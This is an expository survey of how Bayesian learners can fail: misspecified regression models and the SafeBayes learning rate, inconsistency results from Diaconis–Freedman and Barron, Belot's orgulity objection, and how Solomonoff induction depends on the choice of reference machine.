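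Unlike the highly artificial classification model, the model in the regression experiment is one that statisticians fit every day, but nobody has proved that its failure is permanent. With a maximum of 50 or 100 inputs, a known theorem guarantees that the posterior will eventually concentrate on the best model, and in the experiments the learner did recover. With no maximum, the theorem's conditions fail, and Grünwald and van Ommen infer from the growing delay before recovery that the learner would never recover. They call this inconsistency but acknowledge that a finite experiment cannot establish it. They expect it under any prior that gives the best model less than all of the weight, so a low starting weight is not the cause.

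### Giving the data less influence

The repair is to raise each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × likelihood^η

With η = 1, this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0, the learner ignores the data. In the first section's coin example, each head added 0.336 nats to the log-odds for the truth. With η = 0.4, each head would add 0.134.

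The weight still ends up on a single hypothesis. This was a drawback in the example of the 40% and 60% coins, but it isn't here, because one hypothesis gives the best curve.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a small η works by constructing a different model. For each hypothesis, they take the true density of the data and multiply it by

(density under this hypothesis / density under the best hypothesis)^η

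If η is below some critical value, the products total at most one for every hypothesis, so they can serve as probabilities. For the best hypothesis, the ratio is one, so the product is the true density. The new model therefore contains the truth, and the usual theorems for correct models apply to it. The learner doesn't need to know the true density, because it appears in every hypothesis and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the weights. The density under the best hypothesis cancels too, leaving the posterior with likelihoods raised to the power η. The drawback is that the learner needs roughly 1/η times as much data.

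The critical value depends on the truth, so the learner has to estimate a suitable η. SafeBayes, an algorithm that Grünwald published in 2012, works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of values for η. The main experiments used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each point, compute the posterior from the earlier points using that η.
3. Calculate the log loss of every hypothesis on the new point, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
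4. Add up the averages over all the points, and pick the η with the smallest total.

The third step measures how well the learner would do, on average, if it drew one hypothesis at random from its posterior and used only that hypothesis to forecast. In the example with the tilted lines, the mixture's log loss is −0.63, but the average log loss of its lines is about 16.7. A posterior scores well on this measure only if most of its weight is on hypotheses that are good individually.

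An ordinary Bayesian would treat η as another unknown and either give it a prior or choose the value that makes the observed data most probable. The second method minimises the total log loss of the mixture's forecasts. But hypercompression makes that total small when η is close to 1, so the method tends to choose the values that cause the problem. Ridge regression provides a direct test, because statisticians routinely use this method to choose the strength of its pull towards zero, which plays the same role in the average prediction as 1/η. The method gave the best results of all when the model was correct, but it broke down with the in-liers. Putting a prior on η gave essentially the same results.

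In the 2014 experiments, the model selection criteria AIC and BIC both had severe problems on the same data, as did several forms of cross-validation. Cross-validation could find a good η if it scored squared error, but not if it scored log loss.

In the polynomial experiment with 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and the learner predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points as in the control to reach a given error, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than the ordinary rule, and in ridge regression it did better, apparently because the real coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied.

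The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete than these results suggest. Grünwald's proof assumes a fixed limit on the ratio between the probabilities that any two hypotheses give an observation, and normal distributions violate this assumption. The proof also covers the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not the latest posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, list the general proof as a major open problem. They add that the chosen η depends on the order of the data even when that order is meaningless. A smaller η also can't help a learner whose prior puts too little weight near the best hypothesis, a failure that can occur even when the model is correct.

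### Is the example too contrived?

Few real datasets have half their points in exactly the same place. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and concede that anyone who plotted it would probably have picked another model.

Grünwald and van Ommen tested many variations. Moving the in-liers elsewhere, giving them a little noise or changing the true curve made the failure smaller but didn't remove it. Most changes to the prior didn't help. One prior from the regression literature worked well until the share of in-liers increased. The learner also did well when they fixed the noise variance well above the best value, which fits the explanation, since the forecast at the origin can then never become narrow enough. They also cite 2016 work by de Heide, who found several real datasets where SafeBayes substantially outperformed the ordinary rule. This supports using a smaller η on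 some real problems, but it doesn't show how common severe hypercompression is.

A more basic objection is that the learner has the wrong model of the noise. If the class allowed the noise variance to depend on x, it could contain the true distribution, and including tilted curves would not improve the mixture's predictions. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the field, Jewson (2026) accepts that better models would remove many of these problems, but warns that a more flexible model can require a lot of computation and be hard to interpret, and that even very complex models may be misspecified.

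Grünwald and van Ommen reply that people often use models they know to be wrong, such as spam filters, because the models are good enough for a particular purpose. In this regression, the purpose was to find the correct curve, and the ordinary rule failed to find it even though the model class contained it. They agree that the ordinary rule is fine if the purpose is to forecast with a low log loss, as in data compression.

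In this case, widening the mixture would let the learner recover if the added hypotheses were about the noise, but adding more curves would only delay recovery. The learner can't use Bayes' rule to work out which kind of hypothesis it lacks.

### Later ways of choosing η

Other statisticians have proposed different methods for choosing η, often with a different aim. Even when a misspecified posterior settles in the right place, it can be too narrow, so that an interval meant to contain the best value 95% of the time contains it far less often. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared four methods by how often such intervals were right:

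- SafeBayes, as described above.
- A method that matches the information a learner expects to gain from the data to what it would gain if the model were correct.
- A method that matches the spread of the posterior in large samples to that of a bootstrap, which reweights the observed data at random.
- A calibration method that resamples the data and adjusts η until the intervals contain the best value as often as they should.

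All four methods worked in some examples, and in others the model was too wrong for any of them. Calibration usually came closest to the intended coverage, which is unsurprising because it is the only one designed for that, and Martin had helped to develop it. The comparison is little help in judging which method best prevents the large squared errors that SafeBayes was meant to fix. Jewson points out that all four methods choose a single η, which rescales the whole posterior and so in general can't give every parameter the right amount of uncertainty.

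Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, agree that a learner can't estimate η by giving it a prior and updating on the same data, but they show that it can estimate η using held-out data. The learner computes a posterior from the training data for each value of η, then weights each value by how well its posterior predicts the held-out data. They offer two ways to score these predictions. One scores the held-out points separately and is meant for forecasting. The other scores their joint probability and favours an η whose posterior gives high density to the best parameter value.

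On the in-lier data, the choice between these scores would probably matter a lot. The first is the log loss of the mixture on new points, similar to the cross-validation score that failed in 2014. The second should be safer with enough held-out data, because many points together show whether any single hypothesis in the posterior fits them all. This is a prediction from how the scores work, since Lee and colleagues did not test either one on the Grünwald and van Ommen data.

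The learning rate η may also matter less as data accumulate. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 result by McLatchie and others that, in large samples, any η within a fixed range gives almost the same forecasts. This agrees with the ridge experiment, where the ordinary rule eventually recovered on its own. The learning rate matters most when the model has many parameters relative to the number of observations.

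### When the best-fitting value isn't the true one

In the regression experiments, the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence also had the correct curve, so the learner was worse off for missing it. In other problems, the best-fitting parameter value of a wrong model, which economists call "pseudo-true", can differ from the quantity they want to know, such as the average effect of a treatment.

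Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian should treat the two parameters as equal. They remove sampling error by assuming the researcher knows the distribution of the data exactly. Suppose two enormous studies measure the same treatment effect and find 0 and 2. The researcher's model assumes both studies are unbiased, which can't be right. If the studies get equal weight, the pseudo-true effect is 1.

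If the researcher starts with a flat prior on the effect and expects each study's bias to have a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior centres on 1 with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Expecting smaller biases makes the posterior narrower, even though the studies clearly disagree. The researcher is assuming that the biases are as small as the gap between the results allows.

Now suppose the researcher gives a prior weight of one in a million to the biases having a standard deviation of 1. A gap of 2 between the studies is about 10^42 times as probable under this alternative, so it receives almost all the posterior weight. The posterior still centres on 1, but its standard deviation is now 0.71.

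Andrews and colleagues prove a general version for models in which the parameters enter linearly. They start with thin-tailed priors that make the expected misspecification smaller and smaller, and show that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value. They then mix in a fixed prior that allows for misspecification of every size and form. If the data contradict the model, the posterior approaches the one that the fixed prior would give alone, however little weight that prior gets. If the data fit the model exactly, the extra prior makes no difference in the limit. Replacing the thin-tailed priors with heavy-tailed ones can also prevent concentration.

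Widening the prior therefore stops the posterior from settling, which is an improvement here because the data can't show which study is biased. Collecting more of the same data wouldn't help, because the researcher already knows both results exactly. Instead of reporting the pseudo-true value alone, Andrews and colleagues propose an interval centred on it that widens as the data contradict the model more strongly.

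## Bayesian estimates that fail although the truth is not ruled out

The regression learner had the wrong model of the noise. A Bayesian learner can also fail with a correct model if its prior spreads weight over infinitely many hypotheses in an unlucky way.

### Weight on the truth and weight near it

If a learner can list its hypotheses, even in an endless list, it can give each one a positive weight, so the earlier ceiling of ln(1/w) on total error applies whichever one is true. The possible biases of a coin are uncountable, which means no list can hold them all. A smooth prior over the biases gives each single bias zero weight, which makes the ceiling infinite, but its forecasts still converge.

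A similar bound, based on the weight near the truth, shows why. If the hypotheses within a KL divergence of δ from the truth have a total weight of w, the expected KL divergence of the learner's forecasts, added up over n observations, is at most

ln(1/w) + δn

Under a uniform prior, the biases within 0.001 nats of a 70% coin lie between about 0.68 and 0.72 and have a combined weight of 0.04. The total error over 1,000 flips is therefore at most 4.2 nats, of which 3.2 come from the prior weight (−ln 0.04) and 1.0 from the flips (1,000 × 0.001). For longer sequences, a narrower range of biases gives a tighter bound, and the average error per flip goes to zero.

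For a coin or an ordinary die, a Bayesian estimate converges to the truth if the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this condition is no longer enough when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Freedman constructed the first counterexample in 1963.

In a simplified example of this failure, a die has infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and face k comes up with probability 2^-k. The learner puts 98% of its prior on a wrong die, whose face k has probability ¼ × (¾)^(k−1). On average, this die's log-likelihood falls 0.288 nats per roll below the true die's. The rest of the prior is spread over a series of increasingly accurate dice. Die number k matches the truth on every face below k and gives all the remaining probability to face k. Its probability for any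 event is off by at most 2^-k, so the prior gives positive weight to dice arbitrarily close to the truth.

However, the first roll above k rules out die number k. After 1,000 rolls, the highest face is usually about 10, so only dice numbered about 10 or higher remain possible. If die number k started with a weight of e^(−4^k), the remaining dice started about a million nats behind, while the wrong die has lost only 288 nats. The remaining dice's starting deficit grows roughly as the square of the number of rolls, but the wrong die's loss grows only linearly, so the learner becomes certain of the wrong die.

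All the nearly correct dice are close to the truth in one sense, but they give probability zero to faces that do come up. Their KL divergence from the truth, which is the measure that matters for Bayes' rule, is therefore infinite.

### Doob's theorem and its catch

In the late 1940s, Joseph Doob proved a theorem that seems to rule out such failures. If unlimited data would identify the true hypothesis, the posterior almost surely concentrates on it for any prior.

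But "almost surely" refers to the learner's own prior. The theorem allows the learner to fail on a set of hypotheses if the prior gives that set a total probability of zero. A hypothesis with positive weight can't belong to such a set, so the theorem covers every hypothesis on a countable list if each has positive weight. In an uncountable class, every hypothesis can have zero weight, so the theorem may guarantee nothing about any particular one. Even a learner that is certain a coin lands heads one time in three satisfies the theorem, because its prior gives all other biases probability zero.

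Diaconis and Freedman accept that someone who really holds a precise prior can ignore failures on a set of probability zero. But they point out that statisticians usually have only rough opinions and choose the details of a prior for mathematical convenience. With many parameters, those details can outweigh any amount of data.

### A centre that swings between two wrong values

Their main example is the location problem. Each observation is an unknown centre plus a random error, and the learner has to estimate the centre without knowing how the errors are distributed. The learner correctly assumes that the errors are symmetric around zero. Its prior for the centre is a standard normal distribution, and its prior for the errors is a Dirichlet process, made symmetric by averaging each distribution with its mirror image.

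A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process always consists of infinitely many separate lumps of probability. Their sizes are the lengths of the pieces of a randomly broken stick of length one, and their locations are drawn at random from a chosen base distribution. Many small lumps can still approximate any shape.

The base distribution here is the Cauchy, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The prior allows only distributions that put all their probability on separate values, so the learner expects values to repeat. When the real errors follow a smooth curve, no values repeat, and the learner treats each new value as a fresh draw from the base distribution. For the error distributions in the counterexample, the learner therefore estimates the centre as though the errors were Cauchy, however much data it has seen.

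Suppose the true centre is 0 and nearly all the observations fall very close to −2 or 2. In a model with Cauchy errors, the log loss of a centre θ on an observation x is ln(1 + (x − θ)²), apart from a constant. The centre 0 has an average loss of ln 5, or 1.61. The best centres are √3 and −√3, about ±1.73, with an average loss of 1.39. Because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, a centre near one cluster and far from the other has a lower average loss than a centre two units from both. After 100 observations, the total loss of the true centre is about 22 nats higher than that of the best centres.

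On average, the data favour neither of the two wrong centres. Each observation near 2 multiplies the odds for 1.73 over −1.73 by about 14, and each one near −2 divides them by the same factor. The log odds follow the same driftless random walk as for the agent with the 40% and 60% coins, so the learner is usually almost certain of one wrong centre and sometimes switches to the other.

Diaconis and Freedman prove this for a smooth error density with its highest peak at 0 and two side peaks. The mean or median of the same data would find the centre. The Bayesian learner would also find it if the errors had a single peak. It would succeed with a normal base distribution too, because its estimate would then end up close to the mean.

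Freedman's 1963 priors were, in the paper's own phrase, "constructed with malice aforethought", and Bayesians had objected that nobody would use them. The location prior is harder to dismiss as contrived, because the statistician S. R. Dalal had proposed it for this problem. The three-peaked errors are less natural than this prior. Diaconis and Freedman expected similar swings in large finite samples when there are many parameters, but left the proof for later work.

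### Schwartz's condition and Barron's stripes

In the 1960s, Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that prevents these failures. For every δ above zero, the prior must give positive weight to the hypotheses within a KL divergence of δ from the truth. The posterior then concentrates on distributions that give nearly the right probability to an observation falling below any given value. The prior on the endless die violates this condition. The location prior also violates it, because a distribution made of lumps has an infinite KL divergence from a smooth one.

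Andrew Barron showed in 1988 that a learner can meet Schwartz's condition and still get the density wrong. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, describe the example in full. The data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the prior has two halves:

- The first half covers a family of smooth densities, indexed by a number θ from 0 to 1. At θ = 0 the density is uniform, and in general its KL divergence from the uniform is θ. The prior weight is proportional to e^(−1/θ), which is tiny near zero but positive, so Schwartz's condition holds.
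- The second half covers striped densities. For each whole number N, cut the interval into 2N² equal strips, choose half of them, and set the density to 2 on those and 0 on the rest. Each N gets a weight proportional to 1/N², shared equally among all the possible choices.

An observation in an empty strip rules out a striped density. A striped density that survives n observations has 2^n times the likelihood of the uniform density, but when the strips are narrow enough, only about one in 2^n survives, so the two factors cancel. The densities with N above n carry about 1/n of the weight, so the striped half keeps a total score of around 1/n. The smooth half's score repeatedly falls to about e^(−2√n). Ignoring constants, these scores are 0.01 for the striped half and 0.000000002 for the smooth half after 100 observations. The learner therefore repeatedly becomes almost certain that half of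 the interval is impossible.

The learner's forecasts are only slightly worse, because the stripes average out to a uniform density. Schwartz's condition holds, so the earlier bound also applies and the average forecast error goes to zero. As in the regression with in-liers, a mixture can forecast well even though each hypothesis in it is bad. The learner has therefore recovered if it only needs good forecasts, but not if it needs the right density.

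According to Bariletto and Walker, this is still the only known failure of its kind under Schwartz's condition. They prove that, when likelihood ratios are bounded, such a failure requires the posterior to keep returning to hypotheses whose likelihood exceeds the truth's by an exponential factor e^(γn). In Barron's example the factor is exactly 2^n. The prior weight of those hypotheses must then be close to e^(−γn). If it were much smaller, they would get little posterior weight, and if it were much larger, the likelihood of the whole mixture would exceed the truth's by an exponential factor, which the laws of probability rule out in the long run.

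A prior that strikes this balance has to be built around the true distribution, which the statistician doesn't know. Barron's prior is built around the uniform distribution, and the learner succeeds if any other density in its class is true. Bariletto and Walker conclude that such failures are no practical concern. The theorem supports this conclusion for priors that meet Schwartz's condition, but a working statistician proposed the location prior, which doesn't meet it.

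### Changing the prior, or the rule

A wider mixture would help if the added hypotheses gave positive weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, because Schwartz's condition would then hold whatever else the mixture contained. For the die with infinitely many faces, Diaconis and Freedman recommend a prior that gives each face in turn a random fraction of the remaining probability. The learner can choose any prior beliefs about the first few faces and use this procedure for the rest, and it will converge whatever the die's true probabilities are.

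Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that adding a single hypothesis to a prior of this reliable kind can make it fail. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, study a learner that predicts a number from an endless list of yes-or-no facts. It mixes models that use only the first fact, the first two, and so on. The learner always converges with normal priors inside each model, but usually fails with flat priors, which spread weight more evenly.

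*Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) keeps the prior but changes the update. Bayes' rule is equivalent to choosing the new weights that minimise the hypotheses' total log loss on the data, averaged using those weights, plus the KL divergence of the new weights from the prior. The KL divergence is infinite if the new weights support anything the prior excludes. The paper replaces it with a bounded penalty, such as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of weights give to any event. This difference never exceeds one, while the loss term grows with the data, so the data eventually outweigh any prior. The paper applies the result to the location problem and concludes that the learner finds the true centre.

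The result requires that hypotheses worse than the truth also fit the data worse in the long run. The proof treats this as obvious for the location problem, but it doesn't seem to be. The class contains every symmetric error distribution, so for any centre it includes one with a narrow spike at each observed error and its mirror image, which can fit the data arbitrarily closely. The guarantee probably needs a limit on how jagged the error distributions can be. Weakening the prior's influence also removes protection against overfitting, and Mildner and colleagues suggest keeping some of that protection with a penalty that grows with the square root of the sample size.

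### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

The philosopher Gordon Belot turned results like Doob's into an objection to Bayesianism. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013), a learner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one bit at a time, and must judge whether it is eventually constant, meaning that every bit is the same from some point on. No finite amount of data can settle this. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the learner has seen so far, some further data would put its probability that the sequence is eventually constant at one half or more, and other further data would put it below one half.

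Anyone who knows the prior can keep such a learner from ever settling on an answer. They can show it zeros until it leans towards "yes", then varied bits until it leans towards "no", and repeat this forever.

Belot argues that these sequences are typical in a topological sense, which can be defined by a game. Two players build a sequence by taking turns adding a block of bits of any finite length. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can force the result into it whatever the first player does. The second player can push the learner's estimate both ways on every turn, so failure is typical. Yet the learner gives probability zero to the set of all sequences on which it fails, by a theorem like Doob's. Belot grants that non-Bayesian methods also fail on typical sequences, but objects that Bayesians cannot even admit the possibility of failure.

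One group of replies to Belot drops countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The convergence theorems assume this rule. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, observes that Bayesians who drop it can be as humble as they like. Suppose a learner gives probability one half to "all zeros" and one half to "a single 1, equally likely to be at any position". Each position then has probability zero, which countable additivity forbids. After a million zeros the learner still gives each hypothesis probability one half, and if the bits are all zeros it always will. It knows this, so it gives its own failure a probability of one half. This answers Belot, but *Deceptive Credences* (2020) shows that the proposed humble priors also allow a learner to become certain of a false hypothesis.

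Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the argument against agents with one exact prior but argues that it doesn't carry over neatly to agents whose opinions are represented by a set of priors. Each prior in the set assigns probability 1 to its own success, but it can assign positive probability to sequences on which another prior fails. The agent as a whole can therefore be modest without giving up countable additivity, although this doesn't make it succeed more often.

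Others reject the topological measure of typicality. In the game, the second player can also add enough ones to push the share of ones above 99% and then enough zeros to push it below 1%. The share of ones therefore never settles down in a typical sequence, whereas the share of heads in tosses of a fair coin settles at one half with probability one. Cisewski and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that a standard of modesty based on this measure would itself demand extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot did not ask for so much. On their reading, Belot claims only that rationality should permit some doubt, and the criticism does not refute that claim.

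Success also depends on the kind of question. Zaffora Blando proves in *Pride and Probability* that success is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, roughly those in which small changes to the sequence rarely change the answer. For example, finite data settle whether a 1 ever appears, unless the sequence is all zeros. But every sufficiently complex class of problems includes some for which failure is typical.

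Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry disappears if convergence concerns large but finite amounts of data. An agent cannot tell from any finite record whether a sequence is eventually constant, so it loses little by never finding out.

Belot's second example is closer to everyday forecasting. A forecaster announces the chance of snow each day, and someone later compares the forecasts with the weather, separately for days when snow seemed likely and days when it seemed unlikely. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that the average error in both groups will shrink to zero, but on typical sequences it doesn't. These sequences contain long stretches in which it snows exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and any forecaster who had to announce a probability first would fail on them.

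## Solomonoff induction with two different reference machines

The learners described so far failed because someone chose their hypotheses and weights badly. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to avoid that choice. It includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If a computable process generates the data, this prior has a grain of truth, so its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and changing the language can reverse the predictor's early forecasts.

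### How program length becomes a prior

The language comes from a reference machine, an idealised computer that reads a program as a string of bits and prints another string. The machine has to be universal, meaning it can imitate any other computer if the program begins with suitable instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any such list has a program much shorter than the list.

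A hypothesis with complexity K gets a prior weight of about 2^-K, which is the chance that random bits fed to the machine form its shortest program. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string is the chance that random bits make the machine print something that starts with that string. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this prior favours strings with short programs and strings with many programs.

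No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. This limit is known as the halting problem. A computer can only run more programs for longer and raise its estimate each time one of them prints the right string.

### A run of zeros

Suppose a predictor has seen ten zeros and must predict the next bit. Neth compares a "natural" machine, on which "zeros forever" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones", with a "gruesome" machine, on which "ten zeros, then ones" has the shorter program. The name comes from "grue", a colour that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet.

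Some made-up program lengths show how large the effect can be if the predictor considers only these two hypotheses:

| | Ordinary machine | Gruesome machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program for "zeros forever" | 10 bits | 25 bits |
| Program for "ten zeros, then ones" | 25 bits | 10 bits |
| Odds on another zero after ten zeros | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |

Both hypotheses assign probability 1 to the first ten zeros, so the data leave the prior odds unchanged. The ordinary predictor assigns a probability of 99.997% to the next bit being a zero, and the gruesome predictor assigns the same probability to it being a one.

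If the next bit is a zero, both predictors drop the hypothesis of a switch after ten. With its full list of hypotheses, the gruesome predictor might then predict a switch after eleven zeros, or twelve. But it gives "zeros forever" a weight of at least 2^-25, so by the earlier limit it makes at most 25 wrong guesses, compared with at most 10 for the ordinary predictor.

### What a change of machine can cost

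The gruesome machine can run any program written for the ordinary machine if a compiler, code that translates between the two, comes first. If the compiler is c bits long, a program of L bits on the ordinary machine needs at most L + c bits on the gruesome one. The complexity of any string is therefore at most c bits higher on the gruesome machine, a result called the invariance theorem.

A hypothesis's weight then shrinks by at most a factor of 2^c, and the ceiling on total squared error, ln(1/w), rises by at most 0.69c. In the example, c is 15, and the ceiling for "zeros forever" rises from 6.9 to 17.3. A compiler in the other direction, also 15 bits long, accounts for the shorter program for "ten zeros, then ones". Together, the two changes shift the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion.

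The last column below shows how many extra flips a learner needs to identify the 70% coin from the first section if the true hypothesis loses that much weight and the fair-coin hypothesis loses none.

| Compiler length | Largest loss of weight | Rise in error ceiling | Extra coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | factor of 1,024 | 6.9 | 84 |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 69 | 842 |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^301 | 693 | about 8,400 |
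| 1,000,000 bits | about 10^301,030 | about 693,000 | about 8.4 million |

These figures apply only to the exact predictor. A neural network trained to imitate it is discussed separately below.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much the choice of machine can distort a single forecast. In its example, s is the result of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2^-1,000,000 on an ordinary machine. A second machine prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above one half.

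Anyone who knows the string in advance can force any prediction this way. According to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, the result depends on whether the machines or the string is chosen first. If two machines are fixed first, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the string gets longer, but the difference can be arbitrarily large if the machines are chosen after the string.

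Müller's second machine still predicts everything except s well. Its compiler for ordinary programs is one bit long, so its total log loss on any other data is at most 0.7 nats above the ordinary machine's. Favouring a false hypothesis does little lasting harm unless the true hypothesis also needs a much longer program.

### Do the differences wash out?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that a fixed constant matters less and less as data accumulate. According to McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, the standard practice in the field is to fix one machine, not vary it as the data grow, and rely only on conclusions that hold for every universal machine. They illustrate the strength of the invariance theorem with two similar coins, one fair and one with a 51% chance of heads. A run of 1,000 heads is about 400 million times as probable with the biased coin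 as with the fair one, and the ratio keeps growing as the run continues. For two universal machines, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the same data always stays within fixed limits.

The merging of opinions theorem supports the same reply. Each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it, so they all assign probability zero to the same events. Each therefore assigns probability one to the event that its forecasts and the others' converge. But Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of these priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

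Some defenders add that real agents don't start from nothing. People share an enormous record of past observations, and after so much data the choice of machine should hardly matter. But the error bound limits the number of mistakes, not their timing. Consider a machine that reads the start of its program as follows:

- 0 means "print ten zeros, then ones forever".
- 10 means "print a hundred zeros, then ones forever".
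- 110 means "print a thousand zeros, then ones forever", and so on, up to a quadrillion zeros.
- Fifteen 1s mean "run the rest as the ordinary machine would".

After ten zeros, a predictor based on this machine assigns a probability of at least one half to a switch to ones. If the zeros continue, it does the same after a hundred, a thousand and every later power of ten on the list. The compiler is only 15 bits long, but if the predictor sees one bit per second, its last false alarm comes after about 32 million years. Even after a shared record of more than a trillion zeros, three false alarms would remain.

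Neth accepts long-run convergence for the sake of argument but notes that it gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue" after any finite number of emeralds. The reply also covers only prediction. The next case is about agents that choose their own actions.

### Neth's dilemma

A second standard objection to Solomonoff induction is that nobody can compute it. The standard answer is to approximate it, for instance by running each program for a limited time and ignoring any that haven't printed the string by then. Solomonoff called the exact version a "gold standard" for practical methods to approach. Neth argues that answering the objection with approximations conflicts with the appeal to convergence.

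The conflict comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor. But the predictor never predicts it better than random guessing, and it gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. For Laplace's rule of succession, this procedure produces the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., which the rule could not learn.

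An agent that uses a computable approximation gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence, and a second approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. If it does, the merging theorem no longer applies, because the two don't give probability zero to the same sequences. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed in 2018 that one of the priors must then give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards complete disagreement. The choice between an ordinary and a gruesome machine might therefore have a permanent effect.

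If the agent's designers instead insist on guaranteed convergence for all computable sequences, they have to use the exact prior. No physical agent can compute that prior, and the theory then gives little practical guidance.

Neth considers two responses. One is to accept only approximations that agree on what is impossible. But each approximation rules out some computable sequence, so all of them would have to rule out the same ones, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The other is to treat the exact prior as the agent's real opinion and the approximation as a calculating aid. Neth doubts this is possible, because a physical agent can probably only represent and act on a computable prior.

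The argument shows that two approximations may fail to converge, not that they usually will. If both give positive weight to the process that generates the data, both still learn it. With the exact prior, a bad reference machine can only give the true process too little weight, whereas an approximation can be misspecified and give it no weight at all.

### The search for a natural machine

Perhaps we can reject machines like the one that prints s as unnatural because they are hard to imitate. Müller noticed that the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate this one, while this one needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine.

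To make this precise, Müller defined a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit. It then processes the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, and if that machine is universal, the walk moves to it. If the walk had a stationary distribution, it would spend a fixed long-run share of its time at each machine, and those shares would be natural weights. Machines that are hard to imitate would get little weight, and no one would have to choose a starting machine.

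Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of universal machines, each of which almost always leads to the next. The probability of moving to the next machine rises towards one so quickly that the walk has a positive chance of never leaving the chain. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each emulates many slightly altered copies of itself.

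Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller also proved that no set can be the uniquely natural one. If a set works, applying the same computable renaming to every machine's output strings, such as swapping zeros and ones, produces another set that works equally well, because the renamed machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did. Müller concludes that, because of this ambiguity, any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail.

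The same problem affects the simpler proposal to accept only machines with short compilers. A compiler is itself a program, so its length depends on the machine that runs it. If the proposal requires only that a candidate can imitate ordinary machines with a short compiler, the machine that prints s passes, because its compiler is one bit long. If ordinary machines must also imitate the candidate with a short compiler, that machine fails, but only because somebody has already decided which machines are ordinary. The machine with fifteen false alarms could still pass, because its rule takes only a few lines in any common language.

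### Averaging over all the machines

A lemma in Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper on bad universal priors suggests that a Bayesian can't avoid choosing a reference machine by averaging over all of them. Mixing a universal prior, in any proportions, with any other prior that a program can approximate from below gives another universal prior. For example, a mixture with 99.9% of its weight on "ten zeros, then ones" and 0.1% on an ordinary universal prior is still universal. After ten zeros, its predictor would give a one a high probability almost regardless of what the ordinary prior predicted.

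*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) averages the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines, using weights given by a "hyperprior" over the machines. Young proves that every such average is itself the Solomonoff prior of a single machine, and that every Solomonoff prior, however unnatural, can be obtained this way.

In the first half of the proof, Young multiplies out the weights to show that a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture of the original hypotheses, each still with a positive weight. In the second half, Young starts with the prior to be reproduced, finds another universal prior almost identical to it, and gives that one nearly all the weight. The small remaining weight is spread over all the other machines and makes up the difference.

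The arbitrary choice has therefore moved from the machine to the hyperprior. With the two machines in the earlier table, a hyperprior that puts 99% on the ordinary machine gives odds of about 99 to 1 in favor of another zero. Putting 99% on the gruesome machine gives odds of about 99 to 1 in favor of a one, and equal weights give each outcome a probability of 50%. Young acknowledges that the method depends on its hyperprior just as Solomonoff induction depends on its machine.

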